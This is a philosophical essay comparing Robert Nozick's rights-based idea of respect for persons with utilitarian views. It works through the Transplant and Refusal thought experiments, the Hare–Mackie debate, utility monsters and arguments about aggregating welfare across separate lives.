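# Respect for persons in Nozick and in utilitarianism: welfare, wishes and the sacrifice of one for others

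## What can it mean to respect a person?

Respect for persons is the idea that each human being has a standing which others must take into account in how they treat her. Philosophers who accept this idea disagree about what it requires. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, and they think we respect people by counting each person's welfare equally in that total. Robert Nozick thought we respect people by leaving each person in charge of her own life, so that nobody may use her for the good of others without her consent.

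Nozick (1938–2002) was an American philosopher who taught at Harvard and wrote on knowledge, metaphysics and rationality as well as politics. His best-known book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else.

### Two cases

In Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he says no. She could kill him anyway and save all five. Thomson (1985) gives these details in *The Trolley Problem*, building on a puzzle that the philosopher Philippa Foot had raised. Everyone Thomson asked about the case said that the surgeon may not operate.

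Suppose that each of the six people has 40 more years to gain or lose. Operating then saves 200 years of life for the five and takes 40 from the healthy man. Suppose also, as Kamm (2024) does in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, that each of the five is equal to the healthy man in every morally relevant respect. Nobody can then defend the killing by saying that the healthy man is a murderer, or condemn it by saying that the five brought their illnesses on themselves.

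The other case is Refusal. A competent adult, meaning someone able to understand and weigh the decision, has an illness that will kill her without treatment. Treatment would give her 40 more years that would go well for her. She knows all this and declines. A doctor could sedate her and treat her anyway. Nobody else's life depends on whether she is treated.

In Transplant one person bears the loss and others benefit. In Refusal the woman who is forced is also the one who benefits, and her welfare conflicts with her own decision. Someone can be horrified by what the surgeon does in Transplant and still be unsure whether the doctor in Refusal acts wrongly.

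### Utilitarianism and welfare

Utilitarianism is a family of theories. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, picks out four components. First, whether an act is right depends on its good and bad results, and in the classical version it depends on nothing else. Second, utilitarians judge results by welfare, or how well a person's life goes for her. Third, they count people equally, so everyone the act affects enters the calculation to the degree that it affects them, and the person acting gets no extra weight. Fourth, one should bring about as much welfare as possible.

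Changing one component of utilitarianism produces a different theory. An ethical egoist keeps the rest but counts only results for himself, while a broader consequentialist keeps the equal standing of persons but allows other goods besides happiness. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, describes consequentialism as a generalisation of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism along these lines.

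Philosophers hold three main positions in the separate dispute about what welfare is. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants or prefers. A utilitarian who accepts this is a preference utilitarian. Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life better in themselves, even for someone who does not much want them.

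Nozick pictures the utilitarian calculation as a grid with a row for each possible act and a column for each individual. Each box shows how much welfare the act would bring that individual, and the utilitarian chooses the act whose row has the highest total. If one year of life counts as one unit of welfare, the row for operating in Transplant has zero for the young man and 40 for each of the five, for a total of 200. The row for leaving him alone has 40 for him and zero for each of the others, so operating has the higher total by 160. The totals would be the same if any of the six swapped places, which a utilitarian can cite as proof that the calculation is impartial. The grid for Refusal has only one column, with 40 in the row for treating her and zero in the row for letting her be.

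Actual utilitarians have further reasons to keep surgeons from killing visitors. If word got out, people would avoid hospitals and many would die. Frey calls this the argument from side effects. He grants that killing usually has many serious side effects, but notes that this is a fact about how things normally turn out. When a killing has no bad effects on others, the argument gives no reason against it. We can therefore suppose that the surgeon's act stays secret and frightens no one. This makes the case artificial, and Frey observes that critics of utilitarianism are fond of bizarre examples, but it lets us ask whether the young man has a complaint of his own, beyond the 40 years that the sum already includes.

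### Rights, consent and side constraints

For Nozick he does have one, because the surgeon would violate his right. A right in this sense is a claim against others that its holder can usually waive. Philosophers separate claim-rights from liberty-rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with scratching your nose. You have a liberty-right to scratch it if you have no obligation not to, and a claim-right if other people have an obligation not to stop you. Most things we ordinarily call rights combine the two. The claim-right matters most in Transplant and Refusal, where other people have an obligation not to cut, drug or kill.

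To waive a right is to release someone from the obligation that goes with it. Each boxer in a match waives his right not to be hit by the other. The usual way to waive a right is to consent, which here means actually giving permission. It is not consent if someone merely would have agreed if asked, or ought to have agreed. If the young man had said yes to the surgeon, then on a view like Nozick's she would not violate his right by operating, although the physical act and the number of deaths would be the same. In the hedonist's grid, his answer could matter only through its effects, for instance on how much distress he feels.

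The rights Nozick ascribes to people are also negative. They specify what others may not do to a person and include no general claim to help. So the five patients do not have five rights to set against the young man's one. If the surgeon leaves him alone, they die, which is terrible for them, but on Nozick's account she has not violated their rights.

Nozick calls limits of this sort side constraints. They restrict what one may do in pursuing any goal, and are not themselves goals to advance. Someone who accepts side constraints considers only the acts that do not violate them, and chooses the one that best serves her goal. The surgeon's goal might be to save as many patients as she can, with a constraint against killing anyone who has not agreed to die. The constraint rules out the operation before she compares results, but she should still work hard for the five in every other way.

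Those who believe in constraints disagree about whether a constraint holds however high the stakes. Nozick writes in a note that he hopes largely to avoid the question whether one may violate side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". McNaughton and Rawling, in *Deontology*, contrast the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person with the view that a constraint can give way when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. Either position can condemn the surgeon, as long as the deaths of five patients do not count as such a catastrophe.

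### Welfare or wishes, promoting or honouring

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, doubted that an appeal to respect could settle a fundamental dispute of this kind. If he is right, we can't show that utilitarianism is mistaken just by saying that the surgeon fails to respect the young man. The two sides understand respect differently. An opponent of consequentialism may think it means not using people in certain ways, while a consequentialist may think it means treating every person's good as having an equal claim on us. Each can be appalled by the other's view, the opponent because the consequentialist would manipulate people and the consequentialist because the opponent would fail to help people.

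Each side's conception of respect answers two separate questions, and someone could agree with Nozick on one and with the utilitarians on the other. Railton's doubt would be hard to answer if we had to accept one side's conception whole.

Respecting a person could mean respecting her welfare or respecting her wishes. "Wishes" here need not include everything she would like to happen.

Here, a person's "wishes" are only her choices about matters that are hers to decide. The young man's choice to keep his organs is a wish in this sense, and so is each patient's choice to accept a transplant. A patient's hope that the young man will change his mind is not, because it concerns someone else's body.

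The other question is how to respect whatever we have picked, and Pettit's distinction between promoting and honouring helps here. We promote something by bringing about as much of it as possible, and honour it by acting in keeping with it ourselves, even where that yields less of it overall. Pettit used the word "honouring" in earlier work, including his chapter *Consequentialism* (1991), and in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) he explains the idea with two kinds of pacifist. A pacifist who honours non-violence will not fight, even if his refusal means more violence in the world, while one who promotes it will fight a war to end all wars if that would reduce the total. The two often agree in practice. Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed over the Second.

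The same difference can arise over parental care. McNaughton and Rawling imagine someone who wants as much parental care in the world as possible. She must neglect her own children if that somehow leads other parents to give more care than hers lose. A parent who honours parental care looks after her own children instead. Both may think parental care enormously important, so the difference between them is not how much they value it.

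Putting the two questions together gives four combinations.

| Way of respecting people | Guiding rule | May the surgeon kill in Transplant? | May the doctor force treatment in Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting welfare | Produce as much welfare as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Promoting wishes | Get as many wishes as possible satisfied | Yes | Usually not |
| Honouring welfare | Never leave anyone worse off for the sake of others | No | Yes |
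| Honouring wishes | Never override a person's choice about what is hers to decide | No | No |

The table sorts views but gives no reason to prefer one of them. It also leaves out how people should make everyday decisions. Pettit stresses that a consequentialist need not calculate before every choice, since calculating might produce worse results than following a routine. A utilitarian could therefore want doctors to accept, as a matter of policy, every refusal of treatment by a competent patient. She would still be promoting welfare, and would give up the policy if another one promoted welfare better.

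The two verdicts for promoting welfare come directly from comparing the figures in the grid, 200 with 40 and 40 with zero. A maximiser thinks that the surgeon and the doctor must act, which is a stronger claim than the "yes" in the table.

Counting wishes is less straightforward. Five patients have chosen to accept a transplant and one man has chosen to keep his organs, so killing him satisfies five wishes and thwarts one, assuming that the wishes are equally strong. In Refusal the only existing wish to consider is the woman's wish not to be treated. The answer is "usually not" because forced treatment would also give her 40 years in which to form new wishes and act on them. Somebody who counts those future wishes may conclude that they justify thwarting her present one, while somebody who counts only existing wishes will not force treatment on her.

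Honouring welfare is the least familiar combination, and it may not make sense. In the 2000 article Pettit says he is no longer inclined to think that everything one can promote is also something one can honour. A person can honour non-violence by being non-violent, because it is a way of behaving. Happiness is a result, so it is harder to say how someone could act in keeping with other people's happiness except by producing more of it. The rule in the table, never to leave anyone worse off for the sake of others, is one attempt to say how. Under that rule the young man has a complaint, because he loses 40 years for other people's benefit, but the woman has none, because the treatment is for her own sake and leaves her better off.

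Under this rule, the surgeon would have to refuse even if the young man volunteered, because he would still lose 40 years for the sake of others. Someone who honours wishes could let her go ahead. In Thomson's version of Transplant, both ways of honouring people imply that the killing is wrong, one because of the young man's loss and the other because of his refusal.

Nozick is among those who think respecting people means honouring their wishes. He writes that people may not be sacrificed or used for other ends "without their consent", and he denies that the state may forbid people to do things for their own good. But he does not think a single argument establishes both conclusions. His argument that people lead separate lives is meant to show that no one may sacrifice one person to benefit another. He says that "further steps would be needed" to rule out paternalism, which is interfering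 with a person against her wishes for her own good. Someone could consistently accept the whole ban on sacrifice and still sedate the woman in Refusal and save her life.

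## Why do utilitarians think that giving everyone's welfare equal weight is respect?

Many people would think that a surgeon who killed the young man in Transplant because 200 years of life outweigh 40 had failed to respect him. R. M. Hare, who defended preference utilitarianism in *Moral Thinking*, believed that respecting people means weighing their interests equally. He argued for this in a reply to J. L. Mackie, who thought that morality should start from rights. Both papers are in Frey's collection *Utility and Rights*.

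### Equal concern

Hare says that to care about one person is to seek her good. To care equally about everyone is then to seek everyone's good equally, and he takes this to mean giving equal weight to equal interests. Someone who does this will give a large benefit to one person more weight than a small benefit to another, and two equal benefits twice as much weight as one. She will therefore choose whatever produces the most good in total, as utilitarianism requires. Hare found it mysterious that philosophers who believe in a right to equal concern and respect object to this result.

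The argument does not show that caring equally about people's good means adding it up. A father who seeks the good of his two children equally might add up the benefits to both, or he might try to make sure that neither falls far behind the other. Either looks like equal concern. Hare has a further argument for adding, which rests on the meaning of moral words. He thinks that someone who says a person ought to do something commits herself to saying the same about every situation exactly like it, whoever occupies which place, even if she has the worst place herself. If she fully knows what it is like to burn at the stake, she will now prefer not to burn if she were in that position, and her preference will be as strong as that of the person in the flames. Hare concludes that when she judges morally, she has to take on the preferences of everyone her judgement affects, each at full strength.

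Suppose three sisters own a house together. One of them, Ada, lives in it, and the other two want to sell. They could also let her stay and charge her rent. The made-up figures below show how strong a preference each option would satisfy (plus) or thwart (minus).

| Option | Ada | Beth | Clara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge Ada rent | −3 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
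| Sell the house | −9 | +6 | +5 | +2 |

Someone who follows Hare's procedure imagines being Ada, with all of Ada's attachment to the house, and wants not to sell with a strength of 9. She then imagines being Beth, who wants to sell with a strength of 6, and Clara, who wants to sell with a strength of 5. The totals are 11 for selling and 9 against, compared with 4 for charging rent and 3 against. Selling comes out best, and she has favoured nobody. The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar sum by imagining a chooser who does not know which of the people she will be.

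### A fair go

Mackie accepts that a procedure like this takes Ada's interests fairly into account, but he objects that she may still "in the end, have much less than a fair go". Suppose that next year the sisters' father needs looking after. If Ada gives up her job to do it, she loses 10 and spares Beth and Clara 6 each, so the total is again higher if she makes the sacrifice. After both decisions, she has lost 19 and her sisters have gained 23 between them. Her earlier losses give her no extra claim in the third decision.

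A utilitarian can answer that people who have already lost a great deal usually suffer more from the next loss, so Ada's figures will tend to rise. This is often true, but if Ada bears her losses well, she will go on losing. Frey makes the same point about pleasure. A utilitarian who accepts no further constraints may lower one person's pleasure to any level for the sake of more pleasure elsewhere.

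Mackie would start instead from everyone's right to a fair go, which he spells out as more definite rights, including rights to life, health, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, to the products of one's own labour and to an equal share in natural resources. Nearly all of these are prima facie rights, which can give way when they conflict in particular cases. He would settle these conflicts by looking for a compromise that infringes no one's rights more than another's. He rejects minimising the total amount of infringement, because the infringements could then pile up on one person. He also follows John Locke in treating each person's body as his own private property. A utilitarian, he says, must regard everyone's labour, talents and body as in principle common property, to be used in whatever way produces the most welfare, and this fairly describes how the surgeon would have to regard the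 young man's organs.

So far Mackie has only set one theory against another. His stronger objection is that Hare's own procedure need not lead to utilitarianism. He suggests that someone can imagine being everyone "with the boundaries between all these persons still visible and important". In the case of the house, someone could imagine being each sister in turn and still want each of the three to have a fair go. That person might then prefer charging rent, under which Ada loses 3 instead of 9, although the total is lower by 1.

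To support this, Mackie compares the people in a group with the periods of one life. A young adult choosing a plan of life might want no long stretch of it to be too miserable, even if great happiness at other times would make up for it. If that is reasonable within one life, he argues, it is even more reasonable between lives. A man can put up with five bad years more readily because he will have the good years himself. If he has to be both Smith and Jones, but separately, it is much less clear that Jones's happiness makes Smith's misery tolerable.

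Hare replies that "amalgamate" was Mackie's word for combining everyone's point of view, not his own. Hare's critical thinker occupies each person's position in turn and keeps the positions distinct, like a judge who hears each party and then tries to be fair to them all. The comparison may help Mackie more than Hare. A judge settling a dispute over the ownership of a house decides whose it is, and she may find for the party who wants it less.

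Hare has a better answer to the comparison with periods of a life. He asks what Mackie means by "too miserable" and by happiness that makes up for it. Suppose a young man turns down a plan with five years of misery, which he rates at −50, followed by happiness, which he rates at +70. If he would mind the misery more than he would enjoy the happiness, −50 was the wrong figure, and adding the correct figures would also lead him to refuse. If the figures were right, he is being imprudent, so neither case offers a sensible alternative to adding.

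This seems right about one life, but it does not answer the last step of Mackie's argument. Hare's test is whether the good years make up for the bad ones for the person who lives through both. Nobody lives through both Ada's loss and her sisters' gain, except the imaginary person who takes up all three positions. If she thinks of them as three lives lived one after another, she does better overall if the sisters sell. If she thinks of herself as confined to each life separately, then as Ada she loses 9. She could know exactly how each sister feels and still not know which way to imagine it. Nozick, who denied that anyone can balance losses and gains in different lives against each other, would say that only the second way fits the facts.

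Hare also doubted that he and Mackie disagreed very much. Mackie treats only one right as absolute, the right to equal respect in the procedures that settle conflicts between the other rights. Hare thought his own theory also rests on that right, and that a utilitarian could accept all the others as rules for everyday use.

### Two levels of thinking

In one of Hare's examples, a man desperately wants to sleep with a woman who would slightly prefer not to just now. His preference is far stronger than hers, but Hare says that she has a right to refuse and that the law should protect it, even though in this case that means showing more concern for her than for him.

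He explains this by dividing moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles about things like honesty, promises and other people's rights, which they are very reluctant to break and feel bad about breaking. At the critical level, they ask which principles to have, and choose the ones that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. A principle that protects everyone from rape does far more good than one that lets each man weigh his desire against someone else's reluctance. So a utilitarian at the critical level will want people to believe in this right and act on it without calculating.

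Hare imagines an "archangel", a perfectly rational and informed thinker who could do without such principles. Mackie summarises why human beings can't. They lack the time and the facts to work out what would do the most good. Their own interests and affections distort their judgement, and even when they see what is best, they may not have the will to do it. And when someone makes a justified exception, other people copy it in cases where it isn't justified. All this applies to the surgeon. She may be wrong about whether the organs will take, whether the killing will stay secret and whether she has overlooked another donor, and she badly wants her five patients to live. A hospital whose surgeons never kill a patient will almost certainly save more people than one whose surgeons kill whenever they think it worthwhile. Utilitarians therefore have good reason to train surgeons who would be appalled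 at the idea of killing a patient.

Hare has a second answer if we stipulate that the surgeon knows all the facts and that nobody will ever find out. People acquired their moral intuitions in the ordinary world, and he thinks those intuitions have no authority over fantastic cases. He can say that the killing might be right in such a case and also that a well-brought-up person would be horrified by it. This weakens Transplant as a counterexample. It also means that the young man's protection depends on facts about surgeons, and that a surgeon with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, whom Hare would call an archangel, might kill him.

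Frey, a utilitarian himself, doubted that the two levels would be stable. He asked when a person may move between them, setting aside other people's worry that thinking at one level would affect thinking at the other. Suppose the surgeon has some free time and starts to think critically about the principle against killing patients. If she may do this whenever she has time, then any right can be overridden as soon as doing so would increase total welfare, which is the weakness the second level was supposed to remove. If she may not, Hare has to explain why, since critical thinking is the better-informed kind.

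One possible answer is that a good upbringing instills the principles so deeply that she will not want to reconsider them. Frey replies that such principles can become outdated. The person would then keep following a rule after it had stopped doing any good, which a utilitarian has reason to object to. Holding the rule less firmly would make her more likely to notice when it should change, but she would also calculate more often.

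He also doubted that anyone could do the critical calculations with much confidence. It is hard enough to say whether breaking one promise would do more good than keeping it. Someone choosing between "keep promises" and "keep important promises" would have to estimate the effects of each across all the situations in which people make promises, and the biases that made her unreliable in the single case would affect this estimate too.

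These difficulties may be manageable. People do revise their rules from time to time without constantly questioning them, and hospitals review their policies on a timetable. Frey's more basic complaint is that a right is only an "appendage" to a theory unless it bears on what we should do independently of the consequences. On Hare's account, the surgeon, thinking as clearly as she can, would say that she must not kill the young man because people in general do better when surgeons don't kill. That gives her a reason to leave him alone, but his own claim against her enters into that reason only as something useful for her to believe in.

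### People as containers of welfare

Critics have often said that utilitarians see people as containers and care only about what is in them. On Frey's account of the charge, if killing is bad because it reduces the pleasure in the world, then someone who kills a man and brings another equally happy man into existence has made up for the loss. In the best-known image of this view, from *Practical Ethics* by the utilitarian Peter Singer, it does not matter if a receptacle breaks, so long as another can hold the contents and nothing gets spilt.

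Preference utilitarians have a partial answer, because most people strongly want to go on living, and creating somebody else doesn't satisfy that desire. But on their view, if enough people wanted a man dead, their desires could still outweigh his desire to live. Frey's critics would add that preference utilitarians still treat a person as a container, only now for satisfied desires instead of pleasures.

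Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Value Receptacles* (2015), defends utilitarianism by asking what a utilitarian should want. He imagines someone who wants the world to contain as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and who relieves Bob's agony only because doing so reduces the world's pain. If she came to believe that a certain pain was good for Bob, she would still want to get rid of it. Chappell agrees that her attitude to Bob is perverse. But a utilitarian can think that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it, and so relieve Bob's agony for his sake.

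A utilitarian who gives everyone's welfare equal weight might still treat people as interchangeable. Chappell describes Connie, who faces two poisoning victims but has enough antidote for only one. Because she sees that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, she feels completely indifferent, as if she had to choose between a $20 bill and two tens. Something has gone badly wrong with Connie. Chappell's diagnosis is that her only ultimate desire is for as much total welfare as possible, and that she sees each victim as a way of adding to it.

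He thinks that a utilitarian should instead have many ultimate desires, one for each person's welfare. These desires are equally strong but have different objects, just as an art lover may value a painting and a sculpture equally and separately. With these desires, Connie would feel torn, because saving one victim would not make up for losing the other. Even when she accepts a small harm to one person to give another a greater benefit, the benefit outweighs the harm but does not cancel it, and she should regret the harm for the sake of the person harmed. By contrast, someone who spends $5 to get $10 has nothing to regret, because both sums matter only as parts of her wealth.

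Strangers pose a problem, because nobody can have a separate desire for the welfare of each person she has never heard of. Chappell answers that a general concern for all of them can stand in for the separate desires she would have if she knew who they were. This seems reasonable, since a charity worker can send vaccines to children she can't name without seeing them as mere containers for welfare.

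Chappell has, I think, shown that a utilitarian need not regard people as replaceable.

His reply helps Ada much less. A utilitarian with a separate desire for each sister's welfare would sell the house and be sorry for Ada's sake, then be sorry again when the question of their father came up. She might try to make it up to Ada, but only in ways that did not lower total welfare. Mackie was complaining about how much Ada may lose, and regret does not limit that loss. Chappell does not claim that it does. He allows that critics may still think utilitarians reach the wrong verdicts, and denies only that weighing one person's harm against another's benefit treats anyone as a mere means.

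A consequentialist could answer more of Mackie's complaint by changing what she counts as good. Brink (2020) points out in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation* that some consequentialists regard a just distribution as an important good in its own right. If they gave enough weight to the inequality between the sisters, they would prefer charging rent to selling. But this would not help the young man in Transplant. Whoever dies loses 40 years, so someone who cares especially about those who end up worst off will still prefer one death to five.

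In *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons* (2024), Jessica Fischer looks for an objection that such refinements can't avoid. Consequentialists decide how to act by looking at outcomes, and an outcome often includes more than one person. In her view, they have then already grouped different people together, and this violates the separateness of persons. The objection would also apply to Chappell's utilitarian, because she compares outcomes however many separate desires she has. But a lifeguard who can reach only one of two sinking boats has to consider who is in each, and that doesn't seem disrespectful. If grouping people is wrong in Transplant but not in the lifeguard's case, something besides the grouping must explain the difference.

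### The utility monster

Nozick's utility monster is an imaginary being who gains far more welfare from other people's sacrifices than they lose. The problem for utilitarians arises even if the monster gains only slightly more. Suppose that 1,000 people each have possessions that bring them 10 units of welfare, and that the monster would get 11 from each person's share. Each transfer would raise total welfare by 1, so a utilitarian would have to continue until the monster had everything and the 1,000 people had nothing. The total would have risen from 10,000 to 11,000. The utilitarian would have given each person's welfare the same weight as the monster's throughout, and if she followed Chappell, she would also regret each person's loss separately.

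Hare could say that the utility monster is another fantastic case in which our intuitions have no authority. Nobody knows what it would be like to be the monster, and real people usually benefit less from each extra possession as they acquire more. But the monster only exaggerates a familiar difference between people. Mackie notes that two people whose needs are equally well met may still differ in how much satisfaction they get from the same resources, so moving resources to the one who gets more would raise total satisfaction. A cheerful person with expensive hobbies might get more from an inheritance than her depressed brother would, but most people would not think that this alone entitles her to his half.

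In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan find another utility monster in the "multiple occupancy" view of personal identity. On this view, if one person is going to split into two, two people already share the body. A utilitarian who counts each of them would seem to have to count that body's pleasures twice, and someone who was going to split into thousands could outweigh a town. This monster outweighs others because each of its occupants counts for one, not because it has an unusual capacity for pleasure.

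Refusing to add up some gains and losses across people can justify sacrifices to a utility monster that utilitarianism would forbid. Some philosophers accept only partial aggregation: they add up claims of similar size, but hold that no number of much smaller claims can outweigh a large one. Suppose that a monster stands to gain 1,000,000 units and each of its victims stands to lose 10. A utilitarian would oppose the sacrifice once there were 100,001 victims, because their losses would then exceed the gain. Someone who thinks that a loss of 10 is too small to count against a gain of 1,000,000 would allow it however many victims there were. *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops the problem with very short lives. If each victim lives briefly enough, her claim may be too small to count against a larger one, however many victims there are.

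### A year for one person or a minute for a million

People still find it hard to believe that enough small benefits can outweigh any large harm. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, discuss an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. To spare him an hour of severe pain, the station would have to interrupt a football match that a great many people are enjoying. It seems we should help Jones however many people are watching.

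One explanation is that we should never add up benefits to different people, but should compare their claims one at a time. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought this was a mistake. He took the principle that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than any number of other people another minute each. He then imagined a community of just over a million people who apply it once for the benefit of each member.

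A year contains 525,600 minutes. If the community has 1,051,201 members and follows the principle every time, each of them gains one year. If they had instead given a minute to everyone else on every occasion, each would have gained 1,051,200 minutes, or two years. By always favouring the larger individual benefit, they have made every member worse off than she could have been.

This refutes anyone who thinks that an extra minute is worth nothing, since a million minutes add up to about two years, which are worth something. It is also a serious problem for running a health service on the principle, because a health service makes such choices repeatedly. Its implications for a choice made only once are less clear. In the repeated case, each member can prefer the minutes for her own sake, because she gives up one year and gets two. In a single choice, the person who would have had the year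 gives it up and gets nothing back.

Chappell and Meissner argue that the expected value of giving everyone a minute does not depend on what anybody chooses on other occasions, so if a million such choices are better than the alternative, each one must be better taken singly. That follows if all that matters about a choice is how much value it produces. But someone who takes the separateness of persons seriously may think it also matters whether the person who loses is the one who gains, and the single choice and the repeated choice differ in that respect. Parfit's arithmetic shows that we can't always refuse to add up different people's benefits, but it leaves open whether we may always add them up.

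Parfit suggested that we should add up benefits, but give more weight to those for people who are worse off. This explains why Jones comes before the football fans, at least until the number of fans is enormous. It also gives a better answer than comparing claims one at a time when the smaller benefits go to people who are badly off. Five more years for each of a million children with cancer would clearly be better than fifty more years for one adult, although the adult has the largest single claim.

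Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, goes further and turns the objection against the critics. He compares two characters, Amy and Jim. Amy separately wants each person to flourish, so five deaths trouble her more than one. Jim wants only to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, so he stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds somebody worse off. Chappell thinks Amy is obviously the one who values people separately. If each victim matters in her own right, each additional victim must make things worse.

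This argument is convincing against Jim, but few critics of utilitarianism need to share his view. Mackie wants everyone to have a fair go, which is a concern for each person, and he could agree with Amy that five deaths are worse than one. Brink observes that the separateness of persons raises questions about when to add up different people's gains and losses, but doesn't settle them. Someone could add them up freely when deciding whom to rescue and still think that she may not do certain things to one person for the sake of the rest.

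Transplant is a case of this sort, because it involves no small benefits that someone could refuse to add up. Each of the five patients stands to lose as much as the young man does. If the surgeon compares him with the patients one at a time, she finds five ties, and a tie would not explain why she must leave him alone. Killing him would seem at least as wrong if she had only one patient, who needed a heart, even though she would then have no benefits to add together.

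## How does Nozick argue from separate lives to a ban on sacrificing one person for others?

If the surgeon in Transplant has only one patient, killing the young man exchanges one life for another. Nozick points out in a footnote that a theory which only requires us to maximise total value does not forbid this exchange, even if it gives each human life infinite worth, because there is no net loss. He wanted a theory that does forbid it. His argument, which takes up about three pages of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from the undisputed fact that different people lead different lives.

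### The dentist's patient

Nozick begins with ordinary prudence. We go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, do unpleasant work for its results, and save money for our old age. Each time we make a sacrifice for a greater good overall. He asks why some people shouldn't similarly make sacrifices that benefit other people more, for the good of society. We can set out his answer in five steps.

1. It makes sense for a person to accept a loss that brings her a greater benefit later.
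2. In her case the loss and the benefit belong to one life. Society is not a further being with a life of its own, to which one member's loss and another member's benefit could both belong.
3. So benefits to some people do not outweigh a loss to someone else. In Nozick's words, "no moral balancing act can take place among us".
4. Anyone who imposes a loss on one person for the benefit of others therefore fails to respect the fact that he is a separate person, who has only this life.
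5. So each of us is under a side constraint not to do it.

Suppose a filling causes Tom 2 units of pain and spares him a toothache of 10, so he ends up 8 better off. Now suppose the dentist can cure Tom only by taking a piece of Rosa's healthy tooth, which will cause her 2 units of pain. We can still subtract 2 from 10, but nobody ends up 8 better off. Tom is 10 better off and Rosa is 2 worse off. Nozick thinks we hide this when we talk about the good of society.

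Tom also chooses to have his filling. The five steps make no use of this, which is why they do not rule out paternalism.

John Rawls had started from much the same idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought utilitarians take a principle that suits one person choosing for herself and wrongly apply it to a whole society, when the right principles for a society must fit "the plurality of distinct persons with separate systems of ends". But he concluded that we should look for principles all these people would agree to under suitable conditions, and he thought they would agree to make the lowest incomes as high as possible. Nozick thought that forcing some people to bear losses for a better distribution also sacrifices them. Matt Zwolinski (2008) argues in *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* that respect for separateness fits Nozick's politics better than Rawls's. Peter Singer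 also thought that Rawls's objection leads to Nozick's conclusions, but he took this as a reason to reject the objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*.

### Does anyone need a social entity?

In *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, a review first published in 1975, Nagel (1981) calls the social entity a "silly idea" that plays no part in comparing gains and losses across people. We need only believe, as most people do, that a harm to each of ten people is worse than a similar harm to one, or that a great benefit to one person is better than a slight benefit to another. For example, a teacher can mind more when ten pupils fail than when one does without thinking that the class has a life of its own.

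Eric Mack, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick and largely shares his politics, agrees that Nozick makes the utilitarian position too easy to refute here. A utilitarian may start from the general principle that there is reason to accept a smaller burden to prevent a greater one, whoever bears them. She can then treat a visit to the dentist as the special case in which one person bears both. Since she has not extended a principle about single lives to society, Nozick cannot refute her by denying that society is like a person.

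The case of the dentist's patient doesn't show which of the two principles is right, because Tom should have the filling under either one. The utilitarian's reason is that 10 is more than 2. Nozick's principle also requires that both figures be Tom's. The principles differ only about Rosa's tooth, and there Nozick has so far said only that Rosa and Tom are two people, which the utilitarian already accepts.

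The absence of a social entity therefore does not entail Nozick's claim that no balancing takes place across lives, so he has to assert it as a claim about value. Mack reads him this way in a later essay on Nozick. On this reading, each person's life has its own importance, and there is no impersonal standard for weighing the satisfaction of Tom's ends against the satisfaction of Rosa's. Mack (1989), in *Moral Individualism*, had already suggested that this might be Nozick's view. On this view, anyone who imposes a loss on one person must justify it by appealing to a value that is not just a value for some individual, and every such appeal fails.

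This would defeat utilitarianism, but it is very hard to believe. Suppose Rosa has a headache, Tom is having a heart attack, and a passer-by can get to only one of them. If there is no standard for weighing Tom's life against Rosa's headache, the passer-by has no more reason to go to Tom than to Rosa, unless he happens to care more about Tom.

It is hard to deny the weaker claim that Tom's relief does not make up to Rosa for what she loses, since she gets nothing in return for her pain. But a utilitarian can say this too, and one like Chappell's will regret the loss for Rosa's sake. Nozick seems to pass from the weaker claim to the stronger one without noticing. He writes, correctly, that the sacrificed person "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". But it does not follow that there is "no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others", as he writes a few lines later.

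Richard Arneson complains of a slide like this in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), where he says Nozick's whole chapter moves illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". The fact that Rosa and Tom are different people may well count to some extent against taking a piece of her tooth for him, and it might make us insist that his benefit be much larger than her loss. But Nozick needs it to rule out the operation however large the benefit is.

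### From "no good reason" to "a wrong"

Even if Nozick is right that nothing the patients gain outweighs what the young man loses, it does not follow that the surgeon wrongs him by killing him. Mack finds two claims in Nozick's sentence "There is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others". The first is that the greater good of others never requires a person to sacrifice himself and never justifies anyone in sacrificing him. The second is that whoever sacrifices him wrongs him. Nozick clearly intends both, but according to Mack he does not recognise the second as a further claim.

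The case is different if the patient who needs a heart is the surgeon's son, because she could then kill the young man just to save her son, without claiming that the killing serves society or that her son's life is worth more. If nobody can balance one life against another, she cannot say that her son's gain outweighs the young man's loss, but nobody can object that the loss is greater. An egoist could accept everything Nozick says about separate lives and conclude that each of us should use other people whenever doing so benefits us. To forbid the killing, Nozick has to add that the young man's having a life of his own gives the surgeon a reason to leave him alone.

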